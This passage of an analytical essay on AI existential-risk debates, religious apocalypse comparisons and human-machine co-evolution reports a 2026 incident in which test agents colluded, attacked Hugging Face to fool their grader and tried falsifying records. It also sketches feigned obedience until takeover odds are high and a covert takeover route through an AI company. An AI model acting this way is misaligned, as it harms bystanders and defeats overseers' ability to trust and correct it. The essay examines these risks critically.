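IT之家 reports that in his letter to Alexander, Pinker again argued that doomsday scenarios such as the paperclip maximizer rest on confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. According to the site, the scenario also assumes a system that fanatically pursues a single goal. This second assumption is weaker because, as Thorstad argues, an agent with many goals will often refuse to sacrifice all the others to one of them. Pinker still takes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and poorly constrained AI agents seriously,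 and recommends careful engineering with independent oversight. Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%.

### Models made from human writing

The paperclip maximizer also dates from a time when people imagined that programmers would type in a machine's goal. Language models instead learn from an enormous body of human writing. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that large AI models are better understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing or print, than as intelligent agents. If they are right, it is misleading to picture such a model as an alien mind with aims of its own.

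Thorstad cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. To illustrate this, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

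The test shows that the model understood the instruction better than Russell's imaginary system did. But GPT-4o only had to describe what it would do, and it gave up nothing by answering correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the debate has never depended on machines misunderstanding people, because a machine could describe human values perfectly and still act on different ones.

Human writing is not always reassuring either, since it includes plenty of conquest and fraud. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions the worry that AI systems may learn how they are supposed to behave from science fiction about machines taking over. After training models on human writing, companies train them further by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent that spends days trying to pass a test may persist more because of those rewards than because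 of the writing it was trained on. The cultural account therefore applies better to a model that answers questions than to an agent with tools and a long assignment.

### Selection for obedience

Another objection is that developers and users want obedient systems, so disobedient ones will not survive. Companies adjust a model until it follows instructions, customers abandon it if it doesn't, and each new model starts from what worked before. The AI researcher Quintin Pope went further in a 2023 debate, which Shapira published in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope thought that alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims people want, had been "basically solved".

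Liron Shapira replied that an observer of life on Earth a million years ago would have seen fish trained to swim and beavers trained to build dams, and had no reason to expect that a species would one day go to the Moon. Obedience on familiar tasks may likewise be a poor guide to how a far more capable system will behave in situations it wasn't trained for.

Developers can also select only for behaviour they can see. Suppose that if the cancer system tried to seize power and failed, people would switch it off and need thirty years to find the cure themselves. Compared with obeying, success would save 45 million lives and failure would lead to 180 million more deaths. A system whose only goal was to reduce cancer deaths should therefore obey until its chance of success rose above 80%. Until then, it would behave as well as a system whose goals included keeping humans in control, and its developers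 would discover the difference only once it was strong enough to win.

There is evidence of selection. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* notes that OpenAI decided in autumn 2026 not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. But the company had already built the model, and a dangerous system can do harm before any customer can reject it. Selection has also not produced reliable obedience so far. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

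### Whether intelligence brings overwhelming power

Pinker doubts that intelligence alone would enable a machine with the wrong aims to defeat people. In a letter that Alexander quotes, he says that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge "attainable only by observation and experimentation". Even a very clever machine cannot deduce the combination of a safe it has never seen, or how a new virus will spread through a real city. Luuk's simulated scientists faced the same limit; even the best had to wait for their experiments.

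Pinker is right that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but it would not need to be to win a conflict, and its human opponents depend on observation too. It could start with nearly everything people have published and run many experiments at once. Its limited knowledge matters more for how the danger would arrive. If it has to test its weapons or methods of persuasion, people may notice, and wrong guesses will make some of its plans fail.

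Thorstad also questions the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence. Bostrom expects a fast intelligence explosion to put one project so far ahead that it can dominate the world. Without the explosion, Thorstad argues, defenders have to show that AI would be able to cause an existential catastrophe as well as want to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replaces the superpowers with more ordinary sources of power, such as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith moves too quickly from these to the end of humanity. He notes a growing agreement that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so imagining an AI that crashes markets or misfires missiles is not enough to show that AI could cause one.

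That comparison gives a sense of how hard extinction is, but an intelligent opponent, unlike a bomb, could look for survivors and change its plan. The apocalyptic account also covers a permanent loss of control, which could leave most people alive. Even so, Thorstad is right that listing a machine's abilities does not explain how it would get from the first hack to permanent rule.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and calls this the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but objects that they leave other assumptions undefended. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks that the debate over rogue machines distracts from the power of superintelligence itself, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. He adds that people who find a machine revolt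 implausible may wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. His argument gives more reason to worry about AI's power, but it doesn't support premise 3, because people could misuse a perfectly obedient machine.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for both sides. OpenAI had tested tens of thousands of agents on their ability to break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and the test's designers had accidentally made some tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, mostly to help one another cheat, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to Singal, OpenAI did not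 notice until Hugging Face told it.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was marked, so that they could fool the marking program. The motive assumed in early reports was to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed that the program would also check how they had obtained them and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

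Helping one another was also a motive. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others pressed them to do it. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, which appears in the LessWrong discussion of the report.

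In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, agents had tested a way to falsify the record of what they had done. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests but could not rule out better-hidden ones. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to fool the automatic grader. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, says that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

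The agents behaved much as instrumental convergence predicts. Information, allies, access to other computers and control over records are useful for many goals, and here they served the goal of passing a test. The lust for domination that Pinker discusses played no part, but its absence did not protect Hugging Face. The agents' moral understanding did not protect it either, which weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o. But the goal was small and temporary, and the investigators describe no agent that wanted lasting power over people. The incident therefore falls well short of the catastrophic pursuit of power that Thorstad says the argument requires.

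Pinker's point about knowledge also held. The agents experimented repeatedly on the marking system and still misunderstood it. During the week under investigation, they never found a general way around the check, which did not exist. But they went to Hugging Face because of this misunderstanding, so the limits of a machine's knowledge can make it more dangerous to bystanders.

### Poor security or early divergence

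Riemer and Peter, quoted in The Week, attribute the incident to "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and repeat their warning against seeing a mind behind humanlike text. Marcus adds that OpenAI's ordinary safety filters would have prevented the incident, and he does not consider a system uncontrollable if its makers first have to remove the controls. But he concedes that AI is poorly controlled and that a future superintelligence could escape control unless safety work improves radically.

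Others see the incident as the first stage of what they have long feared. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), writes that it matches earlier predictions on more levels than he had thought possible. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares it with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. By that standard, she feels the incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

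The two readings mostly answer different questions. Weak security explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them chose to. A commenter on Cotra's post offers a simpler account of the choice, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found concealment useful. This is probably right about the agents' final goal, but it is also what defenders of premise 3 have predicted all along, because they never claimed that a machine would need to rebel. Riemer and Peter's warning about language is fair, since phrases such as "the agents believed" are shorthand for text the agents produced, but the attack took place however we describe the process behind it.

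METR's report cannot show how much each cause contributed. METR had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, trace the behaviour back to training, or find out whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week of an episode that lasted about two months.

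Another weakness in the evidence about motive is that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because they had more than a thousand very long ones and only six days on site. That model had itself taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. However, the agents had less reason to mislead in their reasoning than in the records they hoped to falsify, because they seemed to assume that the marker would not look at their reasoning. They made no attempt to disguise it.

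Cotra's estimate of "more than 50%" isn't based on a defined scale, and what remains includes the hardest part. Agents would have to hide for months from people looking for them, whereas these agents were, in her words, "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". She thinks they easily could have been sneaky if they had focused on fooling people, but that is conjecture. Nobody has tested it on the model that did most of the work, and the investigators could not even question that model.

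She does, however, describe a route to power that needs no godlike abilities, which Thorstad found missing in other accounts. Agents first establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be capable of within six months. They then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company hands more and more of its work to the agents, until they control how it builds the next models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models too. Each stage requires people to keep supplying chips and delegating work to systems they can no longer check. A company could interrupt the sequence by keeping people in charge of its security and monitoring, but the July investigation already had more material than people could read without AI.

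## The Singularity compared with religious prophecies of the end

Some critics ask why people believe the five premises instead of disputing them. They think the Singularity is a new version of an old religious story in which a corrupt world is about to end and a perfect one will replace it.

An apocalypse was originally a text that unveiled God's plan. Jewish and Christian writers wrote the ancient ones between the second century BCE and the first century CE, under Greek and then Roman rule. Apocalyptic believers hold that evil governs the present world, and that God will soon end that world and create a better one. Millenarians similarly expect society to change soon into a lasting paradise, which Christians often picture as Christ's thousand-year reign. According to Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), some scholars use "millenarian" only when catastrophe comes first, and call the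 peaceful version "millennial".

### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, gave the comparison its best-known form in *Apocalyptic AI*. His main examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in the 1980s that people would copy their minds into machines. Geraci therefore uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean a hopeful movement, though the term sounds like the fear that machines will kill everyone.

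The first parallel Geraci finds is a divided world. In the ancient texts, good is at war with evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, and they blame the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. This parallel is the weakest. Geraci himself points out in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement* (2024) that a divided world isn't enough to make a belief apocalyptic, because believers must also feel that evil is winning. Kurzweil hardly feels that, since under his "law of accelerating returns" evolution and technology improve ever faster.

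Kurzweil's Singularity resembles the imminent end in religious prophecies. Ancient believers thought God had already decided how the world would change. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci describes how Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns replaces God's plan and makes the Singularity both inevitable and near.

Predictions of the Singularity also resemble religious prophecies in promising a perfected world. Moravec expects robots to give people an easy life on Earth, after which machine minds will spread through space and turn the universe into a thinking computer. Kurzweil calls this the universe waking up. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares the two stages to Christ's reign on Earth and the New Jerusalem that follows it.

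The Singularity most closely matches religious prophecies in its promise of a transformed body. Early Christians hoped for glorified bodies, and Kurzweil promises virtual ones. He and Moravec also expect machines to bring back the dead by simulating them. They consider the copy as good as the original because they think a person is a pattern in the brain. Not everyone in Geraci's group agrees; Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

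These likenesses don't prove that the ideas came from Christianity. People almost everywhere fear death, so an engineer could arrive at the same hope without the Bible's influence. Geraci's evidence for religious influence includes Japan, where Shinto recognises a sacred power in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and Geraci concludes that a different religion allows a different way of thinking about machines. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, and he admits that the subject needs far more data.

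Geraci thinks promises like Kurzweil's matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what governments pay for. He doesn't claim to have refuted Kurzweil. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. The hopeful tone persists. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto, in which sentence after sentence begins "We believe", like a creed.

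### Warnings that promise no heaven

Thelot applies the comparison to "AI doomers", people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity. Thelot lists six stages of a typical millenarian story and finds all of them in the doomers' scenario: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. But the prophecy is that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, and the utopia is an age of abundance in which minds live on digitally. Those are Kurzweil's hopes, so Thelot completes the story only by combining the beliefs of two groups that disagree.

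Geraci's own definitions distinguish apocalyptic believers from people who expect an end with no new world after it. He argues that Hollywood's end-of-the-world films are "eschatological", meaning concerned with last things, but not apocalyptic, because no new world follows. He describes apocalyptic believers as "fundamentally optimistic", which hardly fits Yudkowsky, who advised young podcast listeners not to expect a long life.

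The other features fit Yudkowsky and Soares little better. Their machine is indifferent to people rather than evil, and it transforms human bodies only by using them as raw material. They want the present world to continue. They think the end may be near, but that governments can prevent it. Their warning is closer to the Book of Jonah, in which the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city.

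Some of the older hope survives. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Lee Konstantinou's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Yudkowsky's 1998 declaration that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". It also cites the philosopher Émile Torres, who notes that both men still consider a benevolent superintelligence possible one day, perhaps after people have re-engineered themselves. The religious comparison is therefore a better guide to the origins of their movement than to their current argument, since someone with no wish to become posthuman could accept every step of that argument.

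### Anxiety, race and power

Geraci and Robinson summarise the work of the anthropologist Beth Singler, who traces both hope and despair about AI to anxiety. Hopeful people are anxious about present suffering and death, and despairing people are anxious about the future. Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010, appealed to both feelings. In it, an AI would end human suffering but torment copies of everyone who had known it might exist and had not helped build it. Some readers were so frightened that Yudkowsky banned the topic from LessWrong.

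The resemblance to hell is obvious, and Singler's account helps explain why the same circles produce both utopias and nightmares. But people become anxious about real dangers as well as imagined ones, so their anxiety doesn't show whether a danger is real.

Syed Mustafa Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, objects that Geraci leaves out race. When Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", Ali asks who "we" are. He uses "White Crisis" to mean white people's anxiety when others challenge their dominance, and argues that this anxiety adds urgency to plans for surpassing the human condition. Colonial Europeans ranked themselves above peoples they considered less than human. Now that those peoples claim equal standing, Ali argues, the old elite can regain its higher rank by becoming more than human.

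Ali traces this history back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist. Columbus shared Joachim's views and saw himself as a future liberator of Jerusalem. In Ali's view, apocalyptic belief, war against Muslims and colonial conquest were connected long before anyone thought of AI.

Ali has better evidence about who voiced the fear than about what caused it. He describes the community as overwhelmingly white, Western and male. When the British edition of Wired pictured six of "Earth's Guardians" in 2017, all six were white Europeans. This is a good reason to ask whose losses such people count, and Thelot also asks who could afford a digital heaven. But the fear might have spread in this group because it included so many of the people working on AI. Ali says that racial anxiety is only one contributing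 cause, and he offers no way to measure its share. He also wants to judge the plausibility of the whole scenario politically rather than scientifically, which goes too far, because the politics of the people who warn about a machine do not affect what it can do.

### A century of predicted catastrophes

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares fear of AI with earlier fears of technology rather than with the Bible. During the early Industrial Revolution, hardly anyone expected machines to end civilisation. Benjamin Franklin watched the first balloons, foresaw war in the air, and hoped it would persuade rulers that war was foolish. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice.

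Popular fear of catastrophe began after the First World War, when commentators everywhere predicted that more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming, and many people now fear AI. Palladium concludes that people look for far more such catastrophes than actually occur.

The record of predicted catastrophes is better than it looks. Writers between the world wars were right that weapons would become far more destructive, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. Nuclear war and severe warming could still happen. People also act on warnings, and a disaster they have prevented looks afterwards like a false alarm. Nobody would survive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so the record can only contain extinction predictions that have not come true.

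How much the failures should count also depends on which predictions are grouped together. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule of thumb, the next prediction has a 1/(n + 2) chance of coming true after n failures and no successes. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, most of them religious. Two hundred failures would give the next prediction a chance of about 0.5%, while the five technological fears that Palladium lists before AI would give it a chance of 1/7, or about 14%.

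Neither figure is an estimate of the danger from AI. The rule assumes that all the predictions are of the same kind, but a preacher's vision has little in common with an argument about software that has already broken into another company's computers.

### The charge of distraction

Other critics care less about whether the prophecy is true than about who benefits from it. A 2020 essay in Current Affairs complained that famous men who called AI humanity's greatest crisis did not mean search results that demeaned black women, the sale of personal data, or the median wage of $2.75 an hour for people who label training data. The essay argued that the paperclip maximizer better describes a corporation that ruins the climate for profit than an AI, yet that most writers on the Singularity do not criticize corporate power.

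Konstantinou reports more recent versions of the charge. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots" who share the fantasies of Silicon Valley's chief executives, and Marcus thinks they accidentally advertise the companies' products. Yudkowsky had earlier introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them $2.25 million. Altman once joked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

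The charge combines several claims, and the best evidence counts against one of them. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who encountered stories about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the result, cautions that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Funding could still shift away from current harms even if readers worry about both, because a foundation has to divide a fixed budget. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas do push documented harms out of view.

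*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment to AI and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction, whereas critics think the worry attracted the investment. The paper accepts that executives may distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but they could do that without mentioning extinction. OpenAI's decision to hold back its latest model also suggests that safety worries can hurt a company's business, although investors may be impressed by a product too dangerous to sell.

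Belief in a coming end can make people neglect the present. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of evangelical Christians who ignore climate change because they expect the world to end soon. It argues that religious narratives may likewise have led Ord to overrate the danger of AI compared with climate change. However, the evangelicals expect God to put things right, much as Geraci's optimists expect future technology to solve today's problems, so both have less reason to act than people who expect no rescue.

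*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other threats to humanity worse. A government that can't hold a company responsible for biased hiring software will probably struggle to control a dangerous AI agent, so the same laws and inspectors could help with both.

### What the likeness can still show

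Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". This is the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. A woman who grew up with the story of Noah may be quick to fear floods, but if she reports a crack in a dam, somebody should still inspect it. Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the pattern. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci similarly concedes that although no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, Moravec and Kurzweil can at least point to measurable progress, unlike someone reporting a dream.

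If religious origins make a belief suspect, then the opposing assumption that technology will keep making life better is suspect too. Ali cites the writer Erik Davis, who thinks Joachim's three ages prepared the way for the modern idea of progress.

The origins of a belief do matter when the main evidence for it is that many people hold it. If a familiar story would have led people to expect a Singularity regardless of the facts, the number of believers is weak evidence. The comparison is a reason to give less weight to judgements such as MIRI's 90%, but not to ignore what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It is also a reason to distrust predictions of an entirely good or entirely bad outcome. Current Affairs complains that writers on the Singularity offer only "rapture or ruin", when a new technology could easily make some things much better and others much worse.

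The comparison with religious prophecy is most useful for criticizing confident dates for the Singularity. Geraci notes in *Religion among Robots* (2024) that people have been predicting the imminent arrival of human-level AI since the mid-twentieth century. In 2018 he wrote that Moravec's vision seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s. Machine intelligence has since improved enormously, but nobody has uploaded a mind, the part of Moravec's vision that most resembles a religious promise. Lately, forecasters have also erred the other way, expecting less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, Kurzweil's date of 2045 needs a wide margin on either side.

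## How people and machines shape each other

Premise 4 is that people and machines remain separate parties and that people hardly change. Writers on co-evolution mainly dispute the second claim. They argue that people who live with machines for decades acquire different habits, skills and wants, while the machines change along with them. If so, the people who one day face a superintelligence will differ from people today.

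### What counts as co-evolution

In biology, two populations co-evolve when each affects which members of the other survive and reproduce. *Human-Plant Coevolution*, which models the origins of farming, mentions ants and acacias as an example. Some acacias house and feed ants, which drive off animals that would eat the leaves. Trees that feed their ants well get better protection, and ants that guard their tree well get more food, so over many generations each species changes the other.

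Machines do not have offspring as ants do, so a definition of co-evolution that includes them has to be wider. Two parties co-evolve when each changes the conditions under which the other is copied, kept or selected. This definition covers genes, habits that people copy and products that companies keep.

Many close relationships fall short of co-evolution. A carpenter only uses a hammer if neither carpentry nor hammers change as a result. Sparrows that adapt to towns evolve because of people, but this is co-evolution only if people also change because of sparrows. A merger goes further than co-evolution, because the two parties reproduce as one.

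Domestication is harder to classify. *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use* (Kohl, 2025) treats it as a special case of evolution, while *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* describes a range of relationships, from loose association to direct human control over an animal's reproduction. Such control often changes the people too. For example, people bred cattle for milk, and the ability to digest milk as an adult became common in herding societies. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* discusses the archaeologist David Rindos, who asked whether people had domesticated the grass or the grass had domesticated people.

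Symbiosis is a close, lasting association between two species, and biologists distinguish three types by who benefits. In mutualism, both species benefit, as some ants and acacias do. In commensalism, one benefits and the other is hardly affected. By one account, dogs began this way, as wolves living on scraps around human camps. In parasitism, one benefits at the other's expense, as body lice do. A relationship can change from one type to another, so one that benefits both species at first may not continue to do so.

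### Licklider's temporary partnership

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider applied the idea to computers when users still had to submit a problem and wait for the answer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree and a certain wasp. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larvae feed inside the tree's flowers.

In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make the results of six experiments comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He proposed that computers do such clerical work as people think, while people set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results.

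Licklider distinguished this partnership from "mechanically extended man", in which a machine only extends the human arm or eye, and from automated systems whose remaining human operators mostly do the jobs that engineers failed to automate. He described a division of labour that could work without either partner changing the other very much.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between humans and machines to last. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. He described the human role of setting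 goals as certain only "in the early years".

The forerunner of the co-evolution view therefore accepted much of premise 1. He thought people and computers would achieve more together for a time, but he gave no reason why people should still matter once machines could do the whole job.

### Lee's boats and the sea

Edward Ashford Lee, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, argues in *The Coevolution* (2020) that technology evolves in Darwin's sense. He illustrates this with the fishing boats of Brittany, using an example from the French philosopher Émile-Auguste Chartier, who wrote as Alain. Alain concluded that "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Builders copy each boat from another boat, and nobody copies a badly made one because it sinks after a voyage or two.

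The example has the three ingredients of natural selection. Boats vary, builders copy them, and some designs survive to be copied more often than others. A fleet could improve for centuries without any builder understanding why one hull was better than another.

Lee finds the same process in software. In an interview for FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines*, he explains that programmers combine pieces of existing code and add a fairly small part of their own, much as a virus carries DNA from one bacterium into another. Lee calls these reusable pieces the "codeome". Most programs end up in storage and never run again, but a few spread, and other programmers build on them.

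On this account, engineers introduce mutations, and users and the wider culture largely decide which ones survive. Lee suggests in Rorotoko, a site where authors discuss their own books, that teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook. He calls the opposite belief, that every aspect of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision, "digital creationism".

Software also influences people. Facebook changes its users and its designers, who then change Facebook. Programming tools written by earlier programmers guide how the next programmers think. Lee argues that machines already teach people to program, in answer to the worry that machines will learn to program themselves.

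This second half of the argument is essential because Alain's example shows only selection, since the boats do not change the sea. It would show co-evolution if better boats let villagers fish further out, the villages grew and came to depend on deep-water fish, and the fishermen then wanted different boats.

Lee also overstates how little design matters. A modern shipbuilder can test a hull in a tank and discard it before anyone sails in it, and an AI company can try many versions of a model before it releases one. Engineers therefore do much of the selecting, with a purpose in mind. In *Homo ex machina*, a review of the German edition, Kubes (2024) reports that Lee agrees that Google and Wikipedia exist because of many small acts of deliberate design. Lee claims that the sum of those acts far exceeds anything one person or group could have planned. This narrower claim is convincing, and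 few engineers would deny it.

### Illnesses, not invasions

Lee thinks people and technology may be nearing what biologists call obligate symbiosis, in which neither partner can live without the other. He compares computers to human gut bacteria. People rely on both, although he considers a single human far more complex than all the computers on Earth. He expects that switching off every computer would cause mass starvation.

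Kubes points out that the dependence is not yet complete. The human species would survive without its computers, though a great many people might not, and computers still need people as much as people need them. Even complete dependence would not show that the relationship was good. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and neither they nor their host cells can now survive alone. *Endosymbiosis* (2022) cautions that this mutual dependence does not necessarily mean the arrangement benefited both at first.

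Lee concludes from the comparison with gut bacteria that people should treat bad outcomes as illnesses, not invasions. His example is WannaCry, a program that spread around the world in 2017 and locked people's files for ransom. A society that suffers such an attack needs a diagnosis, a treatment and better hygiene, and it has to go on living with computers. He admits that people could become parasites on machines if machines no longer needed them, but he thinks this unlikely.

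The comparison to illness suits WannaCry, and it suits the harm that social media may do to teenagers even better, since nobody is attacking them. It is less comforting as an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, because many illnesses are invasions by organisms that multiply at the patient's expense and evolve resistance to the cure, and some patients die. Lee himself calls his view "no less scary" than the war stories, and Kubes reports his warning that rapid co-evolution can benefit a species while killing individuals.

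In his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee argues that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. He adds that they can still nudge technology, as gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker. But in the apocalyptic account, people lose even this limited influence, which would leave them far worse off.

Lee recommends regulating how people use technology as well as how companies make it. He argues that privacy laws have mostly produced small print and pop-up windows because they try to change companies, while users go on giving their privacy away. If users help shape a product, educating them may work as well as restricting its makers. Kubes complains that Lee never explains how to do this in practice.

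### How choices train a recommender

Lee argues mostly from analogy, but Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe a mechanism that researchers can study directly. They focus on recommenders, programs that suggest what to watch, buy or read, or which road to take. The platform records each choice a person makes, and the company trains its recommender on millions of these records. The recommender's new suggestions influence what people choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training.

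Recommender systems influence people's choices, as advertisers and librarians always have. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders are on every platform, are more persuasive because they are personal, update much faster, and leave a complete record of what people did.

A small error can grow in such a loop. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded eleven offences in one and ten in the other. A program sends officers to the first district because its figure is higher. They find more crime there because they are looking there, while the second district's figure stays at ten. Ensign and colleagues, whose work Pedreschi and colleagues describe, simulated a more realistic version and got a distribution of crime quite unlike the historical one. They also found that the loop no longer reinforces itself in this way if the program reduces the chance of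 sending officers back to a district as it takes in the crimes they discover there.

Recommenders can also make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. *Social Physics* (2026) calls this the "diversity paradox". Suppose ten readers each buy two books that none of the others buy, for a total of twenty titles. If a recommender instead leads each reader to buy one book that no one else buys and the same three bestsellers, each has four titles rather than two, but the group has only thirteen different titles.

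Navigation apps provide a physical example. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers from crowded highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. The suggested route made sense for each driver until too many took it. The resulting traffic changed the travel times the apps used to suggest the next routes.

It is much less clear how often such loops do harm or how large their effects are. Pedreschi and colleagues admit that the available data typically record what users chose, but not what the recommender had shown them or how often the company retrained it. Most studies can therefore trace influence in only one direction. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that results are often contradictory because researchers use different data and methods. It is also hard to keep an untouched comparison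 group in most of these systems. For example, a driver who ignores a navigation app still sits in the traffic it causes.

### A test with chatbot users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loop between language models and their users. They suspected that a model learns people's opinions, repeats them in an authoritative tone, and then learns them again from people it has already influenced.

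They first built a mathematical model in which many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes independent measurements and also listens to the AI, which in turn learns from all the users. The trouble is double counting. A user takes the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what she told it. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

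Trust of 1 here means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product of the number of users and the two trust levels is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. With trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4 and the error becomes permanent. Users who check facts elsewhere would weaken the effect, but Qiu and colleagues do not say by how much.

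They looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted messages as diverse if their concepts lay far apart on the tree. Their main analysis covered only concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

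They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on those dates suggests that the new version caused it. For example, if diversity had been falling by one point a month and began to fall by three, they would attribute the extra two points a month to the switch.

On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which there were data. But over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to rule out the possibility that each new version had simply attracted different people. Among these users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main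 measure was not.

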